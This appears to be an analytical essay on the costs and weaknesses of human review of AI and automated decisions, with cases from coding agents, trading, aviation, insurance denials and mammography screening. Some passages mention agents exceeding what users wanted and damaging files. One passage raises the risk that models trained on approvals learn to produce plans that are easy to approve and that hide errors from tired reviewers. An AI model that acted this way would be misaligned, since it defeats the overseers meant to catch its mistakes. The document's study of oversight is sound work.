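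Approving an action already took only a click, so making approval easier would not have kept people approving every action. Understanding the command was the part that took time, and many users apparently skipped it. In this sense, the effort of oversight still explains why people stopped approving every action, but the remedy is to ask them fewer questions that are easier to judge.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that today's agents tire the people who supervise them and erode the skills that supervision needs. They want developers to add deliberate points of friction, and employers to rotate supervisors and help them keep up their skills. These measures would raise the cost of each check. But if they are right, a firm that only tries to reduce minutes per check could push its supervisors out of decisions faster.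 Their position paper draws heavily on research into older kinds of automation and doesn't measure how much of the shift to automatic approval comes from tiredness.

### When the reviewer makes the result worse

Anthropic's main argument for the new default was that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

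The classifier had also blocked nearly everything that the testers caught. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while they stopped only six that it allowed. If either of them could block a command, the pair would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the tester's answer were final, the pair would have stopped 143. So the same person could add almost nothing or undo most of the classifier's work, depending on who had the last word. (The testers didn't see the classifier's verdict, and a warning might have changed some of their answers.)

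The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little reason to be careful. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and it sells the agent. An earlier Anthropic test was less favorable to the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

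Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users chose their own settings and a model did the grading, so the difference may not come from the type of approval.

Earlier research found that people often lower the accuracy of a good AI system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people using the AI 69%.

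There were two main exceptions. Combinations of people and AI did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, than on decisions, although only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks. And when people were more accurate than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. The paper's explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Most of the systems in these experiments are now old, and as AI surpasses more reviewers, more firms will be in the position of the hotel-review experiment.

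Later results are less discouraging than the average, but they still don't show that human reviewers improve on the AI. In a 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine*, Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients described in written cases. Doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. On these cases, a hospital would have gained no measurable accuracy by paying doctors to work with the AI.

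If a reviewer makes decisions less accurate, reducing the cost of reviews doesn't solve the problem. A cheaper method of checking would help only if it also showed the reviewer something the AI had missed.

However, these experiments score decisions one at a time, so they don't measure the value of having someone who can stop a system that has started to make the same mistake thousands of times.

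### Trading faster than a person can react

People once agreed stock trades with each other on a trading floor or by telephone. On an electronic exchange, a computer matches buyers with sellers, usually filling the order with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. A trading firm that posts prices must also withdraw them quickly when news arrives, before somebody else trades at the old price. Once some firms had computers that could do this in thousandths of a second, and later in millionths, the others had to follow or lose money on trades where speed mattered.

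A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal, so a trader who approved each order would act too late. In the claims office, each extra minute of delay adds a little to the cost of a check, but when firms race for the same trade, even a very short delay can lose it. Firms also saved on traders' wages, but the delay alone would have taken people out of these decisions.

Human control moved to an earlier stage. People now choose the strategy and set limits on order size, the firm's total position and its losses. Software rejects orders that break the limits, while staff watch the results and can shut the system down. People in this role are over the loop, meaning they set goals and limits and review overall results instead of approving each decision. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires brokers with direct access to exchanges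 to apply such limits automatically before an order goes out.

This arrangement failed at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old, unused function, and the new software's instructions switched it on. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

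The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those as well. People were watching the system and had the authority to stop it, but they didn't understand the problem in time.

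Knight had no second technician review the installation, although that step did not have to be done in a quarter of a second. Such a review might have prevented the loss. At the claims office's rate of $0.75 a minute, an hour's review would have cost $45, so the money lost would have paid for about ten million of them. Knight seems to have underestimated how much damage a rare error could do, rather than ignored harm to others, since it bore the loss itself. When decisions are made too fast to check each one, the cheap and useful checks are on the software and limits that people set up beforehand.

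### Flight engineers and the second pilot

Many early jet airliners carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. As manufacturers automated these systems and simplified the controls, they could give the engineer's remaining tasks to the pilots. In the mid-1960s US airlines began to fly jets designed for a crew of two. In August 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a larger model, the DC-9-80, for two pilots.

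The main pilots' union objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that an agreement with the union averted a walkout in March 1981. The government then appointed a task force, which unanimously concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*). Two-person crews had flown 42% of US scheduled passenger departures in 1980, and certified-route airlines made more than four million flights that year without a fatal passenger accident.

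Supporters of the two-person crew also argued from safety. They claimed that a third person with little to do could get bored and distract the pilots, and Boeing claimed that its automated systems would monitor the aircraft more reliably than a third person could. The union replied that an extra crew member helped when the workload suddenly rose and was another pair of eyes to spot nearby aircraft. A 1969 study by United Air Lines and the union had found that the third crew member did notice more traffic. Other studies, many of them by parties to the dispute, differed in which accidents they counted. McLucas and colleagues did their own analysis and found the safety records of the two kinds of crew nearly indistinguishable, which made the third salary hard to justify even though it didn't show that two people were safer.

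Cost alone had not been enough to remove the engineer. United received its first Boeing 737, an aircraft designed for two pilots, in 1968, but union opposition forced it to fly the type with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. For about 13 years, the employees' bargaining power outweighed the airline's interest in saving a salary.

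Aircraft makers later tried to reduce the crew again. Airbus and Dassault approached the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, about single-pilot operations in 2017, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Under the more modest proposal, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other slept, so long-haul flights could carry fewer pilots. EASA commissioned a study, and its *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on simulator experiments, interviews, a survey and earlier research.

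Rutten and colleagues found that current technology could not replace several things the second pilot does. A pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and the available sensors were less accurate than a colleague. A sleeping pilot might need up to 35 minutes after waking to think clearly. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because pilots take one every two hours or slightly longer on average, and the planned solo periods lasted up to two and a half hours.

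EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots. It decided to develop new cockpit technology within two-pilot operations first. It had already moved its target for a decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, as Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reported. The second pilot stayed because European rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove one, and because they had to show equal safety regardless of the savings.

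The pressure on this rule may have been weaker than it looked. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of that. Airlines would also have had to pay for new systems and training first. The rule has therefore held against manufacturers' hopes of a saving, but it has not yet faced pressure from an airline losing customers to rivals that fly with one pilot.

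In September 2026 the FAA announced that it would stop issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two, and that it would withdraw the existing ones, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). These jets had about twice the accident rate of lighter Citations that one pilot may normally fly, but the aircraft differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second pilot. The exemptions had replaced the second pilot with extra training and checks, which many holders neglected. The FAA found incomplete and falsified training records, and 13 of the 14 organisations in one group that held exemptions had lost them or failed to get them extended.

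### How far cost and delay explain these cases

In all of these cases, pay or delay gave someone a reason to remove a person, but lowering the price of keeping that person would seldom have changed the outcome. In fast trading, people were removed almost entirely because of delay, since even a free human check would be too slow. In coding, delay and tedium seem to matter much more than wages. Airlines wanted to drop the flight engineer to save on pay, but the regulator agreed because of the safety record, and United took 13 years because the union was strong. Manufacturers had a similar reason to want fewer pilots on long flights, but the second pilot is still there.

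Even if human review were free and instant, an organisation should drop a reviewer who makes a good system less accurate, and an owner might drop one who catches errors that the owner profits from. None of the cases here clearly documents the second motive. That doesn't show it is rare, because a firm with that motive could always cite the savings instead.

The premise that people are taken out of decisions because checking is slow and expensive fits best where reviewers still find errors that the AI misses, have time to look, and work for a firm that would bear enough of the loss to care. Claims handling fits if the insurer pays for its mistakes. So does the software company that He and colleagues studied, where reviewers couldn't keep up with the code. Cheaper checking could keep people involved in such work if they still catch errors when they spend less time on each decision.

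## When a cheaper check stops catching errors

A firm can cut the cost of a human check fastest by keeping the approval step but skipping the review. In the claims office, a reviewer who only opens a claim and clicks "approve" takes about five seconds, which costs the firm six cents instead of $3.00. This reviewer catches almost no errors, so the office's total cost per claim is about $2.56, compared with $4.30 with the full check and $2.50 with no check.

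If no outside rule requires a check, the firm may as well skip it and save the six cents. But a law, a contract or the firm's own policy may require a person to approve every claim, without anyone measuring the catch rate. In that case, an office that reads its claims and an office that clicks through them both comply, and the second handles each claim for $1.74 less. Competition then removes careful review almost as fast as it would without the rule, while the reviewers' names stay on the decisions.

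### Shorter reviews

Firms more often shorten a review than abolish it. The earlier tables use a 60% catch rate however little time reviewers have, which overstates the value of a short review. If cutting the review from four minutes to two lowers the catch rate to 40%, the check costs $1.50 a claim but saves the firm only $0.80 in errors, down from $1.20. The firm still loses $0.70 on every claim it checks, and reviewers correct eight of every 20 errors instead of 12. To break even, the two-minute check would have to catch 75% of errors, more than the four-minute check does.

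The table uses a simple curve fitted to these two points. The curve assumes that a reviewer with unlimited time would catch 80% of errors, and that every two minutes of review halves the number of those errors still uncaught.

| Minutes per check | Catch rate | Cost of the check | Firm's gain or loss per claim | Society's gain or loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | $0.75 | −$0.28 | +$1.12 |
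| 2 | 40% | $1.50 | −$0.70 | +$1.70 |
| 3 | 52% | $2.25 | −$1.22 | +$1.89 |
| 4 | 60% | $3.00 | −$1.80 | +$1.80 |
| 8 | 75% | $6.00 | −$4.50 | $0.00 |

On this curve, no length of review saves the firm as much as it costs. Even the first minute, which finds the most errors, costs $0.75 and saves $0.47. With a fixed catch rate, a one-minute check earned the firm $0.45 a claim and would have spread through the market. In the model of the shrinking share, the share of firms using the two-minute check now falls from 90% to half in about 16 years instead of 37. A short check would save more than it costs if reviewers could spot most errors at a glance, but a firm can't tell from review time alone whether they can.

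People with too little time also tend to divide it badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 test answers that an AI had graded and 20 minutes to check the grades, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

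Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged claims for procedures that were not on Cigna's list of accepted procedures for the diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50.

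At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full-time for two months.

The fast sign-off also changed which claims Cigna refused. The usual denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor read the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay small bills. Once a denial cost almost nothing, refusing them became worthwhile. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a denial of this kind. The cheaper human step let Cigna make more of the decisions that most needed checking.

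Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, said the system speeds up payment of routine claims, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company also says the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". A list of matching codes is far simpler than today's AI, but the doctor's signature has the same weakness with either. The records include the number and speed of the denials, but not how many were wrong. In 2025 a federal judge let part of a class action proceed because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, Courthouse News reported. In August 2026 the parties were still asking for more time in a joint stipulation.

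Cigna's slower reviews had a similar problem. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly dashboard that listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed these requests, took longer and found mistakes in the files that nurses sent her. One had the mother's name instead of the newborn patient's, and another had the wrong part of the body. Day asked how the company measured quality and how often patients won appeals against its doctors' decisions, but says nobody would tell her. Her managers put her on a plan to raise her productivity score and warned that she could lose her job.

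Cigna says that the four minutes was an average, that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, and that it forbids rubber-stamping. But Day's manager wrote in 2019 that volume counted towards raises and bonuses. Day describes an employer that could see how quickly she worked and paid little attention to the errors she found. Hers is one former employee's account, and it doesn't establish what share of errors reviewers caught.

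An employer can also set staff a target for agreeing with an algorithm. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used one to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. Internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping actual stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. A lawsuit alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals against denials based on these predictions, but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% is not the algorithm's error rate. With so few appeals, though, the company would hardly notice if its reviewers caught no errors.

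Newer systems keep the same formal safeguard, a clinician's sign-off. Large insurers said in 2026 that AI never denies care, but their software decides which requests a clinician examines closely, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. A pilot programme in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, requires a licensed clinician to make every decision not to pay. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued in March 2026 for records of how the programme performs. The public doesn't know how often the clinicians catch a mistake.

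### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Reviewers may stop looking closely even when nobody hurries them. Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the matter less themselves. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow the system's advice against the available evidence. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reported that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. London police officers who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots in flight-simulator studies made errors about 55% of the time when the system was wrong, even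 though they had the information to catch the mistake.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, and it can affect even someone who doesn't trust the system at all. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that interrupts a coding agent's user five times with one that interrupts hundreds of times. By about the three-hundredth harmless request, the user is primed to click "approve" and lets a malicious one through. This is a modelling paper rather than a study of people, but software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported similar behaviour. They had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under pressure.

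Requests that are hard to understand make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Rare errors encourage both habits. A claims reviewer who spends four minutes on each claim sees an AI error about once every three and a half hours. If the AI improved to one error in 1,000 claims, the reviewer would see one every 67 working hours and would find that approving was right nearly every time.

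The best evidence on the effect of repeated exposure comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents in public repositories. Over about seven months, 400 people each did at least ten of these reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. From the earliest tenth to the latest tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical size of the pull requests did not change. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

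Yu and colleagues interpret this as habit replacing inspection, but the agents also received updates during the period, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also inspect and comment less. Approving a change takes fewer comments than objecting to one, so some of the link between the two trends is automatic. The rise was clear only for GitHub Copilot, and the estimates for the other three agents were compatible with no change.

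Reviewers who no longer do the work themselves can also catch fewer errors because they forget what a mistake looks like. But the claims reviewer can miss errors long before that happens because they don't expect to find any.

### How a reviewer who approves everything can look accurate

If 20 of 1,000 claim decisions are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all is right 98% of the time but catches none of the errors. Signal detection theory explains why this score is so uninformative. It separates a reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones, from their threshold, how suspicious a decision must look before they object. The catch rate is the hit rate, the share of wrong decisions the reviewer objects to. Objecting to a right decision is a false alarm.

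Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong claims and objects to 1% of right ones. In the theory's standard model, how suspicious a claim looks follows a bell curve, with a higher average for wrong claims than for right ones. The distance between the two averages, written d′, is about 2.6 standard deviations for this reviewer. The reviewer can still choose very different thresholds for objecting without changing d′.

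| Reviewer's policy | Errors caught, out of 20 | Right decisions overturned, out of 980 | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Get as many decisions right as possible | 8 | 3 | 98.6% |
| Treat a missed error as ten times worse than a wrongful reversal | 15 | 28 | 96.7% |

The reviewer who catches the most errors has the lowest accuracy, lower even than a reviewer who never reads a claim. But if a missed error does ten times the harm, that reviewer is the most useful of the three. A manager who ranked reviewers by accuracy, or by how often they agreed with the AI, would reward the wrong one.

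The best threshold depends on how rare errors are and on what each mistake costs, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out for people working with automated classifiers. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least

((1 − e)/e) × (h/M)

times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. Here e is the AI's error rate, h the cost of a wrongful reversal and M the cost of a missed error. If h and M are equal, the ratio is 49 at an error rate of 2% and 199 at 0.5%. When the AI improves that much, a reviewer who aims only to get the most decisions right will catch 22% of errors instead of 41%, without becoming any less skilled or attentive.

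*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people working with AI often report accuracy and agreement, and so miss such shifts in the threshold. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found, in a signal detection model of people taking AI advice, that accepting more of it raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. Accepting more advice therefore suits someone who wants the right answer on average, but it is a poor strategy for a reviewer whose job is to find the AI's mistakes.

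### Remedies that raise the price

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears people down, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models will learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve. Reviewers would then miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, and haven't shown that it has happened.

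To add deliberate friction, they recommend that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. They also recommend that employers rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, schedule regular practice without AI and stop setting output targets that discourage scrutiny.

Suppose the extra questions in the claims office add a minute to each review, and breaks and practice take up a tenth of the paid day. The check then costs $4.17 instead of $3.00. If the catch rate rises to 80%, society's gain from each checked claim grows from $1.80 to $2.23, but the firm's loss grows from $1.80 to $2.57. Even a perfect catch rate would save the firm only $2.00 per claim. The remedies therefore improve the check but make it harder to keep for a firm that bears a quarter of the harm. A firm that bore the whole $400 would gain $2.23 per claim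 and have good reason to adopt them.

Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals are compatible with cheaper checks. They also want machines to verify whatever needs no judgement, agents to present related actions in one batch, and clear limits on which actions need approval. These changes reserve reviewers' attention for the decisions that need it and probably save money. The conflict is over the remaining reviews, because Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to think more about each one, while a firm under competitive pressure wants each one to take less time.

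They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines, by arguing that someone using a search engine only has to judge a result, while an agent's supervisor has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can make up for a tired reviewer or one with the wrong expertise. They also concede that users may prefer systems without the friction. A vendor that adds it could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, so competition discourages these remedies among companies that sell agents as well as those that use them.

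### Green's objection to oversight duties

A check that catches nothing can do more harm than no check if people permit a risky system because they think someone is checking it. Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that most research shows people can't do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems by giving the public a false sense of security. Responsibility then moves from the vendors and agency leaders who chose the system to front-line staff who have little power over it.

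Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to sentence defendants with the help of COMPAS, a program that scores their risk of reoffending. The court had doubts about the scores' accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to address those doubts. Green replied that judges often depart from such scores in harmful ways, for example by detaining people whom the program would release. In his view, if the court didn't trust the tool without a judge, it had little evidence for trusting it with one.

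The research is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to tasks in which people and a system together decide more accurately, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But even if human oversight sometimes works, his second criticism applies whenever an authority permits a system because a person will check it and doesn't ask whether the check works.

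Green wants agencies to give evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before they may use an algorithm. Most of his cases are courts, police forces and welfare agencies, which don't lose customers to rivals. So competition is only one reason a check can become a formality, and reducing competitive pressure wouldn't remove the others.

### How to measure a check

An organisation can test a check directly by planting errors. It adds decisions it knows are wrong to the reviewer's ordinary work, counts how many the reviewer catches, and makes sure none takes effect. Anthropic used this method to compare its classifier with human testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

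If the claims office plants 100 errors and reviewers find 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to detect a drop from 60% to 40%. At $3.00 a review, the test costs $300 plus the work of inventing realistic errors, which is little compared with the $300,000 a year that a large office would spend on reviews. Realistic errors are hard to invent, though, and a reviewer who finds obvious planted mistakes may still miss the subtle ones that the AI actually makes. Planting many errors at once also makes errors less rare, so reviewers become more alert than usual and the test overstates their normal catch rate.

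Override rates, meaning how often reviewers change the AI's decision, cost even less because the firm's records already contain them, but they are easy to misread. The four-minute reviewer changes 1.2% of claims. Someone who reversed 1.2% of claims at random would have the same override rate and catch almost no errors. Guidance from European and British regulators treats agreeing with an algorithm too often as evidence that the decision is really automated, and Green objects that asking for more overrides doesn't make them correct. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for changes instead, such as reviews getting shorter while approvals stay the same. They warn that employers could turn this monitoring into surveillance of staff, and that people who know which number they are judged on will aim for it.

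In a blind second review, another person decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's decision or the first reviewer's. If the second reviewer finds 14 errors and the first had found nine of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 64%. Unlike planting errors, this method tests the reviewer on the AI's real errors and estimates how often the AI is wrong. But it needs many cases. At a 2% error rate, the office would have to spend $15,000 reviewing 5,000 claims again to find about 100 errors. The method also overstates the first reviewer's catch rate if both people tend to miss the same difficult errors.

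All of these measures should count false alarms as well as hits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found in an experiment that people approved fewer unsafe agent actions when they could see the relevant evidence, but it warns that an interface has not succeeded if people reject everything. It proposes next showing reviewers deliberately wrong summaries and counting how many they notice. This would extend the use of planted errors to the tools that help people review faster.

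Firms have little reason to run such tests voluntarily, because a firm that finds a catch rate of 13.6% has created evidence that a claimant could use against it. But a firm that waits for complaints learns about the problem late. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that scrutiny can fade long before any failure gets through. Firms that sell careful review to customers who can't see it have the most to gain from testing, since results from an outside tester who chose and planted the errors would give those customers a reason to pay for the check.

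## Reviewing fewer decisions

Shortening every review lowers both the cost and the catch rate. A firm can instead keep each review at four minutes and review fewer claims, which works well if it can tell beforehand which claims the AI has probably got wrong.

### Sending people the riskiest cases

Risk-based review means sending a person only the decisions most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if wrong. The break-even rule for the whole office also applies to each claim separately. The firm should send a claim to a reviewer if

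p × k × L > C

where p is the probability that the AI's decision on this claim is wrong, k is the catch rate, L is the loss the firm would bear and C is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the expected avoidable loss. With a $3.00 check, a 60% catch rate and a $100 loss, the rule selects claims with more than a 5% chance of error.

Errors usually cluster in the harder claims. A claim with handwritten notes and three parties who blame each other is harder than one with a single clear invoice. Suppose the office computes a risk score for each claim, and the 20% of claims with the highest scores contain 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 claims, reviewers then read 200, which contain 16 of the 20 errors, and catch 9.6 on average. The reviews cost $600 and save the firm $960, or $0.60 and $0.96 for each claim the office handles.

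| What people review | Review cost per claim | Errors caught, out of 20 | Firm's total cost per claim | Society's gain per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.00 | 0 | $2.50 | $0.00 |
| Every claim | $3.00 | 12 | $4.30 | +$1.80 |
| A random 20% | $0.60 | 2.4 | $2.86 | +$0.36 |
| The riskiest 20% | $0.60 | 9.6 | $2.14 | +$3.24 |

At $2.14, the firm that checks has lower costs than the firm that doesn't, so competition now favours the check. In the model of the shrinking share, the proportion of firms using it would rise from 10% to half in about 30 years. Society is also better off than if people reviewed everything, because the other 800 reviews would cost $2,400 and prevent only $960 of harm.

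All of this depends on the score. To break even, the riskiest fifth of claims must hold at least half of the errors.

The external loss remains. If the full $400 harm from an error is counted, any claim with more than a 1.25% chance of error is worth reviewing, but the firm reviews only those above 5%. The firm also still has no reason to check refusals that cost it nothing, no matter how accurate the score is.

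In his letter to The Business Times, Pan suggested that banks choose which cases to review based on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. He would have a person review a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty, but perhaps not the work of an agent assembling documents within tight permissions. Uncertainty corresponds to p, while value at risk and reversibility affect L. Customer impact affects a bank's calculation only to the extent that the bank pays for it.

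### Learning to defer

A risk score estimates where the AI is likely to be wrong, but human review helps only where the reviewer is more likely to be right than the AI. Suppose the AI and the reviewers each get 30% of claims with blurred photographs wrong, because nobody can see the damage. Reviewing those claims gains nothing. Suppose also that on claims a phone call to the claimant can settle, the AI errs in 10% of cases and a reviewer in 2%. If each error costs the firm $100, letting the reviewer decide these claims saves $8 a claim before the cost of the review, even though the AI's error rate is a third of its rate on the blurred photographs.

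Learning to defer is a way to find the second kind of claim. Developers train a model on past cases for which they have the AI's decision, a person's decision and the right answer. If the model keeps a case, the training procedure charges it for the AI's error, if any. If it hands the case over, the procedure charges it for the person's error plus the cost of the review. A model trained to minimise the total charge will hand over a case when

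expected loss from the AI's decision − expected loss from the person's decision > cost of review

Developers can train the model that makes the decisions at the same time. It can then trade some accuracy on cases that people will handle for more accuracy on the cases it decides.

Collecting the data takes a lot of human work, because people have to decide many cases that the AI could have handled alone, and somebody has to establish the right answers. The model is also fitted to the particular people who supplied the data, so if the office hires new reviewers or doubles their workload, the model will still assign cases based on the old reviewers and workload.

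### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people can review less without missing more comes from breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more.

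*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reported on the first 80,000 women. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 compared with 83,231) and found more cancers (244 compared with 203). The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The AI gave its top score to 7% of examinations, which contained 85% of the cancers found in the AI group, a much higher concentration than in the claims example. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour.

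The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference, 82 cases against 93, could easily be due to chance.

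Screening sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This difference may somewhat overstate the AI's benefit. The raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) show 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, but the true numbers should have been similar because participants were assigned at random. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some may never have caused harm. Still, nothing in the trial suggests that the AI group's radiologists missed more cancers, although they did little more than half the reading.

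Part of the explanation may be that radiologists could see the scores. Lång and colleagues expected this to make them more suspicious of high-risk examinations and less suspicious of the others. Signal detection theory predicts the same for the claims office. Among the riskiest fifth of claims the error rate is 8% instead of 2%, so a reviewer who only wants to get the most decisions right should object on weaker evidence. If the errors are no harder to recognise than before, this reviewer catches about 63% of them instead of 41%, with no extra skill or time. Lång and colleagues also warn that seeing the scores could lead radiologists to over-rely on the AI as they get used to it.

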